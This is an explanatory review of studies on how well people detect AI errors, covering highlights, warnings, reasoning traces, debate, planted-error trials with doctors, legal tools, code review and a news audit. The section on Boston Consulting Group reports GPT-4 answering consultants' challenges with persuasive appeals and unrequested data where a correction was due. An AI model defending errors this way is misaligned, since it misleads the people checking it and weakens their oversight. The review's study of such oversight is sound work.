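Highlights can fail even when they are perfectly accurate. Do and Geyer of IBM gave 148 IBM employees short AI-written biographies of little-known people. Human annotators had marked every fact as right or wrong, and 43% were wrong. Each participant read four biographies, all in the same version, and after each one judged whether a statement from the original text was correct. Participants could follow a link to the person's Wikipedia page.

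| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Tasks in which people opened the link | Trust in the AI (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 58% | 3.2 |
| Wrong facts highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% | 3.2 |
| Right facts highlighted in blue | 78% | 60% | 3.3 |
| Wrong facts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Wrong facts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.9 |

The orange highlights marked every error and nothing else, yet people who saw them misjudged a third of the statements. They did no better than people who saw plain text, and possibly worse, though the difference was not significant. Perhaps some readers took the colour as emphasis. Others may have relied on the highlights instead of opening the link, but the differences in link use were not significant either. With 27 to 33 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

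People made significantly more correct judgements when the wrong facts were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted in orange. For example, the vague version might say that a man moved to another country in the 1950s rather than to Paris in 1950. People who read the vague version accepted fewer wrong statements than those who saw the orange highlights. The researchers found no significant difference between versions in how often people rejected right statements.

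Removal worked because the annotators had found every error, so people never read them. It did not make people better at catching errors. An automatic filter would miss some, as Goodfire's probes did with 44% of false claims, and readers would then meet those errors in a text they trusted more than the original. The experiment didn't test that situation, so it can't show whether the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

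### Warnings from company advisers

Many people now get AI answers through a company's own service, such as an airline's chatbot or a medical assistant. Blanchard and colleagues argue that these customers want to finish a task, such as changing a booking, and are not thinking about whether the adviser is accurate. They reviewed the evidence on how people handle hallucinations from such advisers, without running a new experiment, and found few direct studies. Most of the 18 studies they compared come from related settings, such as AI search, quizzes and simulated advice.

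The reviewers distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. By their count, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. If a warning lowers reliance, researchers often can't tell whether people checked and found errors or just rejected more answers. Measuring satisfaction instead doesn't solve this problem. In one experiment on choosing a car, people who used an AI search tool enjoyed it more than others enjoyed ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

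General warnings are the easiest measure for a company to adopt, but the evidence for them is the weakest. In a randomised trial with medical students, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a message that cast doubt on AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

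More specific warnings look more promising. When Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, those people caught more of its errors on three kinds of task. An airline could similarly tell customers that its chatbot is often wrong about refund deadlines, if it has tested the chatbot well enough to know. None of the studies compared riskier subjects with safer ones, so it is still unknown whether customers would be more careful with the riskier ones without a warning.

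A company's marketing may also weaken its warnings, because customers who hear that an adviser is reliable have less reason to check it. A disclaimer may not protect the company if they fail to check. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

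## Experiments with people: reasoning traces, explanations and counter-arguments

Chatbots also give reasons for their answers, either by showing some version of the reasoning trace or by writing an argument after reaching an answer. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The justifications in the CSIRO study had a similar effect.

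### Five ways to present the same answer

Palod and colleagues compared the common kinds of explanation in one experiment with 125 high-school graduates. They wanted problems that participants could follow but probably not solve, because people who can work out the answer have little need for an explanation. They therefore used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology.

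Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group of 25 saw only the answer. Three other groups of 25 each saw one addition to the answer, which was either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, or a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct. The last group of 25 read reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

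The paper's main table gives the share of correct judgements and the share of right answers that people accepted. Half of the answers were wrong, so the share of correct judgements is the average of two rates, right answers accepted and wrong answers caught. Therefore

$$\text{wrong answers caught} = 2\times\text{correct judgements} - \text{right answers accepted}.$$

For people who saw only the answer, this gives $2\times53.8-60.9=46.7\%$.

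| What people saw | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.6% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.8% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% | 41.9% |
| Both sides | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

Even the best groups judged only 60% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. With the full trace, people accepted about 15 more of every 100 correct answers but caught no more of the wrong ones. Another table in the paper reverses the order of the two catch rates, giving 46.0% with the trace and 45.8% with the answer alone, so they are best treated as equal. Only the two-sided explanation raised both the acceptance rate for correct answers and the catch rate for wrong ones by more than one or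 two percentage points.

### Do the numbers support the claims?

In Palod and colleagues' own figures, the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust, although they write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with showing no explanation. People shown one-sided explanations accepted 58% of wrong answers, compared with 54% for people who saw only the answer. But they also accepted 74% of right answers, compared with 60%, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted. The four-point rise in accepted wrong answers is a concern if it is real, but with groups of 25 it could easily be due to chance.

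The full trace improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided explanation did, contrary to the paper's claim that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved it. People who read the trace accepted 76.0% of right answers and 55.2% of wrong ones, a gap of 20.8 points. People who read both sides accepted 67.7% and 46.9%, which is the same gap. Sensitivity was between 0.5 and 0.6 for both groups and about 0.2 for the answer-only group. The trace and two-sided groups differed in how much evidence people wanted before accepting an answer.

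Whether traces or two-sided explanations are better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the same rates held for 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, readers of two-sided explanations would catch about 8 more errors than readers of traces but reject about 75 more right answers. Two-sided explanations would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

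The statistical evidence for any of these differences is thin. Palod and colleagues compared the two-sided group with each of the other groups on three measures (correct judgements, wrong answers accepted and right answers accepted), which makes twelve comparisons. The only significant results were that the two-sided group made more correct judgements than the answer-only group (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group (p = 0.017). Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve tests.

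Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they thought they might solve it with more time, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly with both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. When they said they could not solve it, they did slightly better with the full trace (58.9%) than with both sides (56.7%). When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did best with no explanation (80.0%) and worst with both sides (61.5%). Perhaps the counter-arguments made them doubt things they knew, but these subgroups are even smaller.

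Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and full traces 56.5%. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. Their judgments were less accurate when they found the trace helpful, with 56% correct compared with 67%.

A confusing trace seems to have been a weak but useful sign that the answer was wrong. Going by the published figures, about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. People reacted far more strongly than that difference justified, and were much too ready to accept an answer when they felt they had understood it.

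### Counter-arguments and debate

One of the problems in the experiment asks for the value of

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx .$$

R1 chose $\pi^2/4-2$, which is correct. The case against this answer listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, which would lead to another of the four options, but it did not identify any mistake in R1's solution. A model that has to argue against every answer will always produce something, so a counter-argument is not in itself evidence of an error. The reader has to work out whether the objection applies.

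In a debate, each side can reply to the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants then chose again.

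The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, true or false, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This fits the weak results for one-sided explanations. People can't tell whether an adviser is right if it argues equally well for true and false statements.

The evidence for a gain from debate is weaker than it looks, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If that low score was partly bad luck, accuracy would probably have risen on a second attempt even without the debate. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups of that size, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and chance could also explain the difference between the two groups' final scores.

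People had some sense of when a debate had led them to the right answer. Carro and colleagues pooled these judgements with those of participants who went on to discuss the debate in small groups. After the debate, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence. Combining the votes of several people also helped, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate with others did not improve accuracy further.

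AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who wants to use debates to catch errors therefore can't assume that a small model can replace a human judge.

Carro and colleagues summarise earlier experiments, which also had mixed results. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a source text that the judge could not. When debaters and judges had the same information, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. A debate seems most likely to help when it brings out evidence that the judge would not otherwise have seen.

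### When the reader knows more than the AI

Sometimes the reader has evidence that the AI lacks. A manager may have met a job candidate when the AI has only the résumé, so the AI's reasoning can be sound given the résumé and still lead to a bad decision. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, with 752 people who played hiring managers.

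Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula based on these ratings determined who should be hired. Fit counted most, with one point worth 1.5 points of education. Participants learnt the pattern from ten past decisions. For the first 20 candidates they saw only education and experience, the only ratings the AI ever received. For the next 20 they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it.

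For every candidate, participants made their own decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct one. Some saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Others saw a brief version of its reasoning, with one line of argument, or an extensive version with three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
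|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained with the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Every group agreed with the AI less often once they could see personality fit, so participants did use that information. But those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about 4 points more often than those who didn't, and the new information improved their accuracy by 2 to 3 points less. Both effects were statistically significant. Extensive reasoning was hardly more persuasive than brief reasoning, so shortening it would not have solved the problem.

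The smaller gain may overstate the harm. The gain is accuracy in the second half of the experiment minus accuracy in the first half. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when agreeing with the AI was usually sensible. If reasoning raised first-half accuracy by one point and left second-half accuracy unchanged, the gain would fall by one point without anybody making a worse decision.

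A common suggestion for preventing overreliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. Everyone in this experiment decided first, and seeing the reasoning still increased their agreement with the AI. The effect might be larger without that step. It might also be different for experienced recruiters, who would have more confidence in their own judgement but might find the AI's professional language more convincing.

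### Finding planted errors

A more direct test of whether people check reasoning is to put a known error into it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some of the reasoning was error-free, while the rest left out a necessary step, contradicted itself or contained an invented detail. Participants said whether they saw a factual or logical error, and six AI models did the same task.

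| Planted error | People who reported an error | AI models that reported it (lowest to highest rate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% (false alarms) | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People missed about a third of the contradictions and invented details, and three-fifths of the missing steps. Missing steps are harder to find because the reader has to notice something that isn't there, whereas a contradiction gives her two sentences to compare. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which would not really be a mistake. Missing steps matter because they seem to be common. They were the most frequent fault when Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade unedited reasoning by the six models.

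People who missed an error rated their trust in the AI at 3.1 out of 7, almost the same as the 3.2 from people who read reasoning without errors, while people who noticed an error rated it 2.0. People who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues do not claim to know the direction of that effect. People may look less carefully at reasoning that leads to a conclusion they like, or they may stop agreeing once they find a flaw.

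Confident wording, with phrases such as "without doubt", lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%. These averages seem to include reasoning without errors, because the average for flawed reasoning alone would be about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms, which would not be a loss. The experiment also used moral questions without an agreed answer, so it measured whether people noticed bad reasoning, not whether they accepted wrong answers.

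AI checkers caught far more omissions when their instructions were more specific. They caught 31% when asked generally to look for errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error. The false-alarm rate was 20% with both prompts. With a third prompt that concentrated on omissions, they caught 90% but also raised a false alarm on half of the clean reasoning. A similar list of things to look for might help human readers, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

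People found far more errors in a smaller experiment on how reasoning is laid out. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to short arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The solutions typically had about four steps. Each participant saw the same problem in six layouts, some with a planted miscalculation or false premise and some without an error.

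| Layout | Errors noticed | Right step identified | False alarms | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96% | 60% | 13% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 92% | 95% | 8% | 22% |
| Several solutions with a majority vote | 93% | 73% | 13% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 96% | 57% | 19% | 26% |
| Series of smaller questions | 92% | 90% | 21% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 96% | 52% | 17% | 14% |

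(The second column covers only people who said which step was wrong. Another 10% saw no difference between the layouts.)

The layout hardly affected whether people noticed an error, but it did affect whether they could locate it, which matters to someone who has to correct the answer. They correctly identified the faulty step 21 times out of 22 with plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 12 times out of 21 with the plan, the most popular layout. The evidence for a difference in false alarms is weaker because it rests on small counts, 2 out of 26 for plain reasoning and 5 out of 26 for the plan.

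The high detection rates are probably due in large part to the design. Each layout had between 24 and 46 trials with errors, and participants who saw the same problem six times could compare the solutions. Answering "I cannot determine" also counted as noticing an error. Lim and colleagues don't break the detection rates down by type of error, so their results can't show whether miscalculations were easier to spot than false premises.

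### When checking is easier than solving

Still, people would plausibly do better on these problems than on the others in this section, because anyone who can do arithmetic can recompute a line. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people verify only when the effort is low enough.

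The integral shows how an explanation can make checking much easier than solving. R1 first used symmetry. The values $1/(1+e^x)$ and $1/(1+e^{-x})$ add up to 1, so the two halves of the range combine into the integral of $x^2\cos x$ from 0 to $\pi/2$. The hard part is to find a function whose derivative is $x^2\cos x$, which took R1 two rounds of integration by parts. The trace gives the function as $(x^2-2)\sin x+2x\cos x$, and a reader can test that in one line:

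$$\frac{d}{dx}\bigl[(x^2-2)\sin x+2x\cos x\bigr]=2x\sin x+(x^2-2)\cos x+2\cos x-2x\sin x=x^2\cos x .$$

Substituting $\pi/2$ and 0 then gives $\pi^2/4-2$. The check works even if the trace doesn't faithfully record how the model reached its answer, because the derivative is the same however the model found the function. But a reader who has forgotten how to differentiate can only judge whether the working looks competent, which it can even when it is wrong. Palod and colleagues put their participants in roughly this position.

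An answer is sometimes easier to check than its explanation. Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, the expression inside this integral is never larger than $x^2$, so the integral must be less than about 2.6. The other three options are above 4, so a reader could confirm R1's choice without reading its reasoning.

Chen and colleagues' participants had no such check for their hiring decisions. They could have confirmed every statement the AI made about education and experience without learning anything about personality fit. A reminder that the recommendation did not take the interview into account might have been more useful to them than the reasoning, although they already knew this and many still followed the AI too often.

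## Trials and studies at work: medicine, law, consulting and software

Most of the people in those experiments judged answers outside their own field. Professionals know more about the subject and bear some of the consequences of a mistake, but they also work under time pressure, and their employers often adopt AI to save time.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using the usual reference materials, and could also consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the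 six cases. The errors were subtle, but according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, a trained doctor should have been able to spot them.

Three doctors who did not know which group had written each answer graded the diagnoses and reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). For the participants' first-choice diagnosis, the gap was 18 points. MedPath's copy of the trial registration shows that a partly correct diagnosis earned half marks, so the 18-point gap is not a share of errors caught.

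These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation mattered, because half of the cases in the flawed group had correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three cases would have been about 28 points. Not every doctor looked at the advice, either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

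But the trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis alone scores well with correct advice and badly with wrong advice, even if the wrong advice never changed her mind. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from correct advice helping one group, not from wrong advice harming the other. In another experiment, with 223 health professionals, wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below a baseline without AI, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so at least some of the harm is probably real.

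Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through similar written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, a difference that could be due to chance. These times cover the whole case, so any time saved on the diagnosis may have offset time spent reading and checking the advice.

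### A warning on each case

A second trial with planted errors tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with training in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

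The doctors with ratings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the drop that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial, though the comparison is rough because the doctors and the model differed. The ratings came from separate models that assessed each recommendation, so they could provide real information about it, unlike the confidence labels in Warren and colleagues' chatbot study, which had no link to correctness.

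The overall score doesn't show how the ratings helped. Doctors may have rejected more wrong recommendations, accepted more right ones, or both. The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so either could have caused the improvement. If the other models that produce a rating make the same mistake as the first, the doctor sees a green light on wrong advice.

Both trials used written cases, and the doctors who received advice got flawed advice on half of them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from such static tasks. A doctor in a live consultation is still gathering information when the advice arrives and may have less time to question it.

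### How much expertise helps

Neither trial compared experienced doctors with beginners, but an older kind of experiment did, without using a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

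| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion for a mammogram was wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often. In a teaching exercise described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students did not reliably distinguish helpful AI influence from harmful influence.

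Members of the public did better than this in the CSIRO experiment, catching about 74% of wrong answers when they had the source article. But their task was far easier, because the article settled the question, while a radiologist has to interpret an image that may be ambiguous. When they had only the AI's justification, they caught about 41%, and the participants who judged exam problems in Palod and colleagues' experiment caught between 42% and 53%. Those rates are close to that of the very experienced radiologists.

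So expertise makes a large difference on a given task, but having something definite to check against may matter just as much. Consistent with this, the same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch more errors might gain more from showing them the guideline or test result behind a recommendation than from giving them another course on the limits of AI. No trial here has tested that directly.

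### Invented cases in finished legal work

Lawyers usually have a source to check. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of two AI tools with upper-level law students. The tools were Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The trial took place in October and November 2024, according to its registration (Barry, 2024, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*), so both tools are now about two years old.

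According to Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing to a client or analysing a complaint. They did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, which gives up to 254 pieces of work in each condition. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, which sells Vincent, quotes the number of hallucinations the researchers found in the students' work.

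| | Hallucinations found | Per 100 pieces of work |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent AI | 3 | 1.2 |
| No AI | 4 | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 11 | 4.3 |

(The last column assumes that every student completed every task.)

These counts are unusually relevant to which errors people accept, because they come from work the students considered finished and include the errors they failed to remove. *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)*, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, notes that some of the cases o1-preview supplied were "entirely fabricated". But nobody can calculate a catch rate from these counts without knowing how many hallucinations were in the tools' original output. If o1-preview gave the students 15 invented cases and 11 survived, they were poor checkers, but if it gave them 200 and 11 survived, they were very good ones.

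The counts are also too small to rank the conditions with much confidence. vLex's announcement that Vincent hallucinated even less than law students rests on a difference of one hallucination. Even the gap between o1-preview and no AI is uncertain. If each of those 15 hallucinations had been equally likely to come from either condition, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. The published paper claims more cautiously that Vincent avoided introducing more hallucinations. That could be because retrieval produced fewer errors, or because students found it easier to check answers that came with sources.

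The quality of the work improved in four of the six tasks, mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Accuracy changed much less, and its scores barely improved with Vincent and fell in one task, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. This could make a supervisor's job harder, because a partner who takes careful writing as a sign of careful research would trust these drafts more without good reason.

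LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the students also worked faster, with Vincent cutting the time per task by 14–37% and o1-preview by 12–28%. These figures combine writing time with any time the students spent checking. A 20% saving on a five-hour memo would give a lawyer an hour to check the cases it cites. Whether she does will depend partly on whether the firm has already promised the saving to its client.

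Two law firms and the two universities' law schools paid for the trial. Schwarcz and colleagues report that OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools but no money. The main limitation in applying the results to legal practice is that the participants were students, who had less experience than practising lawyers and would not face a judge if a citation turned out to be false.

### Asking the model to defend itself

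A professional without a convenient source may challenge the model instead. In a study called *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to recommend strategic business decisions. They challenged it by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies and disagreeing with its conclusions. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, GPT-4 responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes with large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. The researchers named this "persuasion bombing".

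Accounts of the study differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, while *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them* (Ferrazzi and Smith) reports 72. The smaller figure may be the number of consultants who challenged the model. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* counts 132 attempts at validation and claims that the model answered every one with more persuasion instead of a correction.

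The study concerns people who asked the model to check its own work, which is a request for another self-report. Its findings don't extend to independent checks, such as recalculating a profit margin from the client's accounts, because the model's persuasiveness can't change the result. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one given by Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, who told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", meaning human review of AI output.

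A persuasive reply also doesn't show that a consultant accepted an error. The net harm depends on how many consultants gave up a sound objection, compared with how many dropped a mistaken one because the model was right. If GPT-4 defended right and wrong answers equally forcefully, as the single adviser did in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the consultants couldn't tell from its defence whether an answer was right.

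Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubts that the consultants' task had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model's persistence would be less of a fault. An earlier experiment with 758 BCG consultants did include a business problem with a right answer, and BCG says the researchers knew that GPT-4 was likely to mislead anyone who relied on it completely. Downes also objects that the model dates from 2023. Later models may respond differently to a challenge, but if they change their answers too readily, challenging them would be no more useful as a check.

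### Twice the code, and who reads it

Software companies keep better records than any of these fields, because they log every proposed change and every review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers used the coding tools Cursor and, later, Claude Code, and the period covered several generations of models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

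The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI adoption probably caused only part of that increase. Comparing each developer with their own earlier output, and allowing for company-wide changes, gives a gain of about 1.46 times. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the study was not a randomised trial.

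The number of people reviewing code grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by shifting review to AI tools.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so for every 100 before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, even though the percentage fell. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment, and those reviewers may have read the code carefully or not at all.

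After the target was set, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision than other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. They received about 9% more human comments but needed no more rounds of revision. The 20% figure measures elapsed time, including hours when a change was waiting for someone's attention. It doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading, which determines whether a check is worth doing.

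The slowest reviews got slower too. Before the surge in volume, 90% of the pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more changes skipped this kind of review.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether AI-generated code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. In open-source projects, however, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by AI agents were merged faster on average, and suggests that they may be smaller and more focused. Less scrutiny may also explain the faster merging, since *On Autopilot?* (2026)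 found that most open-source changes written by people together with AI were closed without any explicit review.

It isn't clear that AI authorship itself leads people to skip reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people whose work gets little review caused it.

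### What a flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues found little sign in the company's records that more bad changes got through as fewer people read the code. The share of proposed changes that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a reviewer who approves everything produces a high one. The revert rate is more informative, since people revert a change only after finding a problem. If people had previously been stopping many changes that would have broken the product at once, and the AI reviewers had let such changes through, reverts should have risen sharply. They did not, which is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

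But the rate depends on how many changes are faulty and on how many of the faults someone notices and undoes. Suppose 4% of changes have a serious fault and developers revert half of those. The revert rate is

$$0.04\times0.50=2\%.$$

If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and developers revert only a quarter of them because fewer people know the code, the revert rate is still 2% ($0.08\times0.25$). But the faults left in the product rise from 2 to 6 per 100 changes, and with 3.1 times as many changes, the total rises more than ninefold. The study gives no evidence that this happened, but a flat revert rate could not rule it out.

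Developers also often correct a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the same developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before adopting AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Some of these fixes may be repairs to AI-written code, while others may be for old faults that developers finally had time to fix. To look for a link, the researchers checked what developers did in the week after their changes were merged. Those whose changes were AI-written were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than specifically with repairs, although the researchers couldn't trace a fix to the change that caused the fault.

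AI-written pull requests were about 7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. The study did not measure whether developers undid AI-written changes less often than other changes.

Some damage, such as working code that nobody understands well enough to modify, would take longer than the study to appear. A company could look for it by having experienced engineers closely review a random sample of merged changes, much as METR did with AI-written fixes that had passed their tests.

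## Real use: audits, reported failures, and whether people check

Outsiders can audit chatbots and other finished products by putting a sample of questions to the version the public uses and having people check the answers. Court decisions and news reports also record errors that reached a judge or a reader, but they don't count the outputs that were right.

### News answers, checked by journalists

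*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest audits, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences, and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added a slant that its source lacked.

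They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least some problem in 81%.

| Answers with a significant problem | Gemini | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 76% | 37% | 36% | 30% | 45% |
| With sourcing | 72% | 15% | 24% | 15% | 31% |

The 45% figure includes sourcing problems, and an answer with no sources counted as having one even if everything in it was true, so it isn't a hallucination rate. Journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, which is closer to what most people mean by the term. The four assistants ranged from 18% to 22%. Gemini's poor sourcing accounts for much of the 45%. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers had a significant problem.

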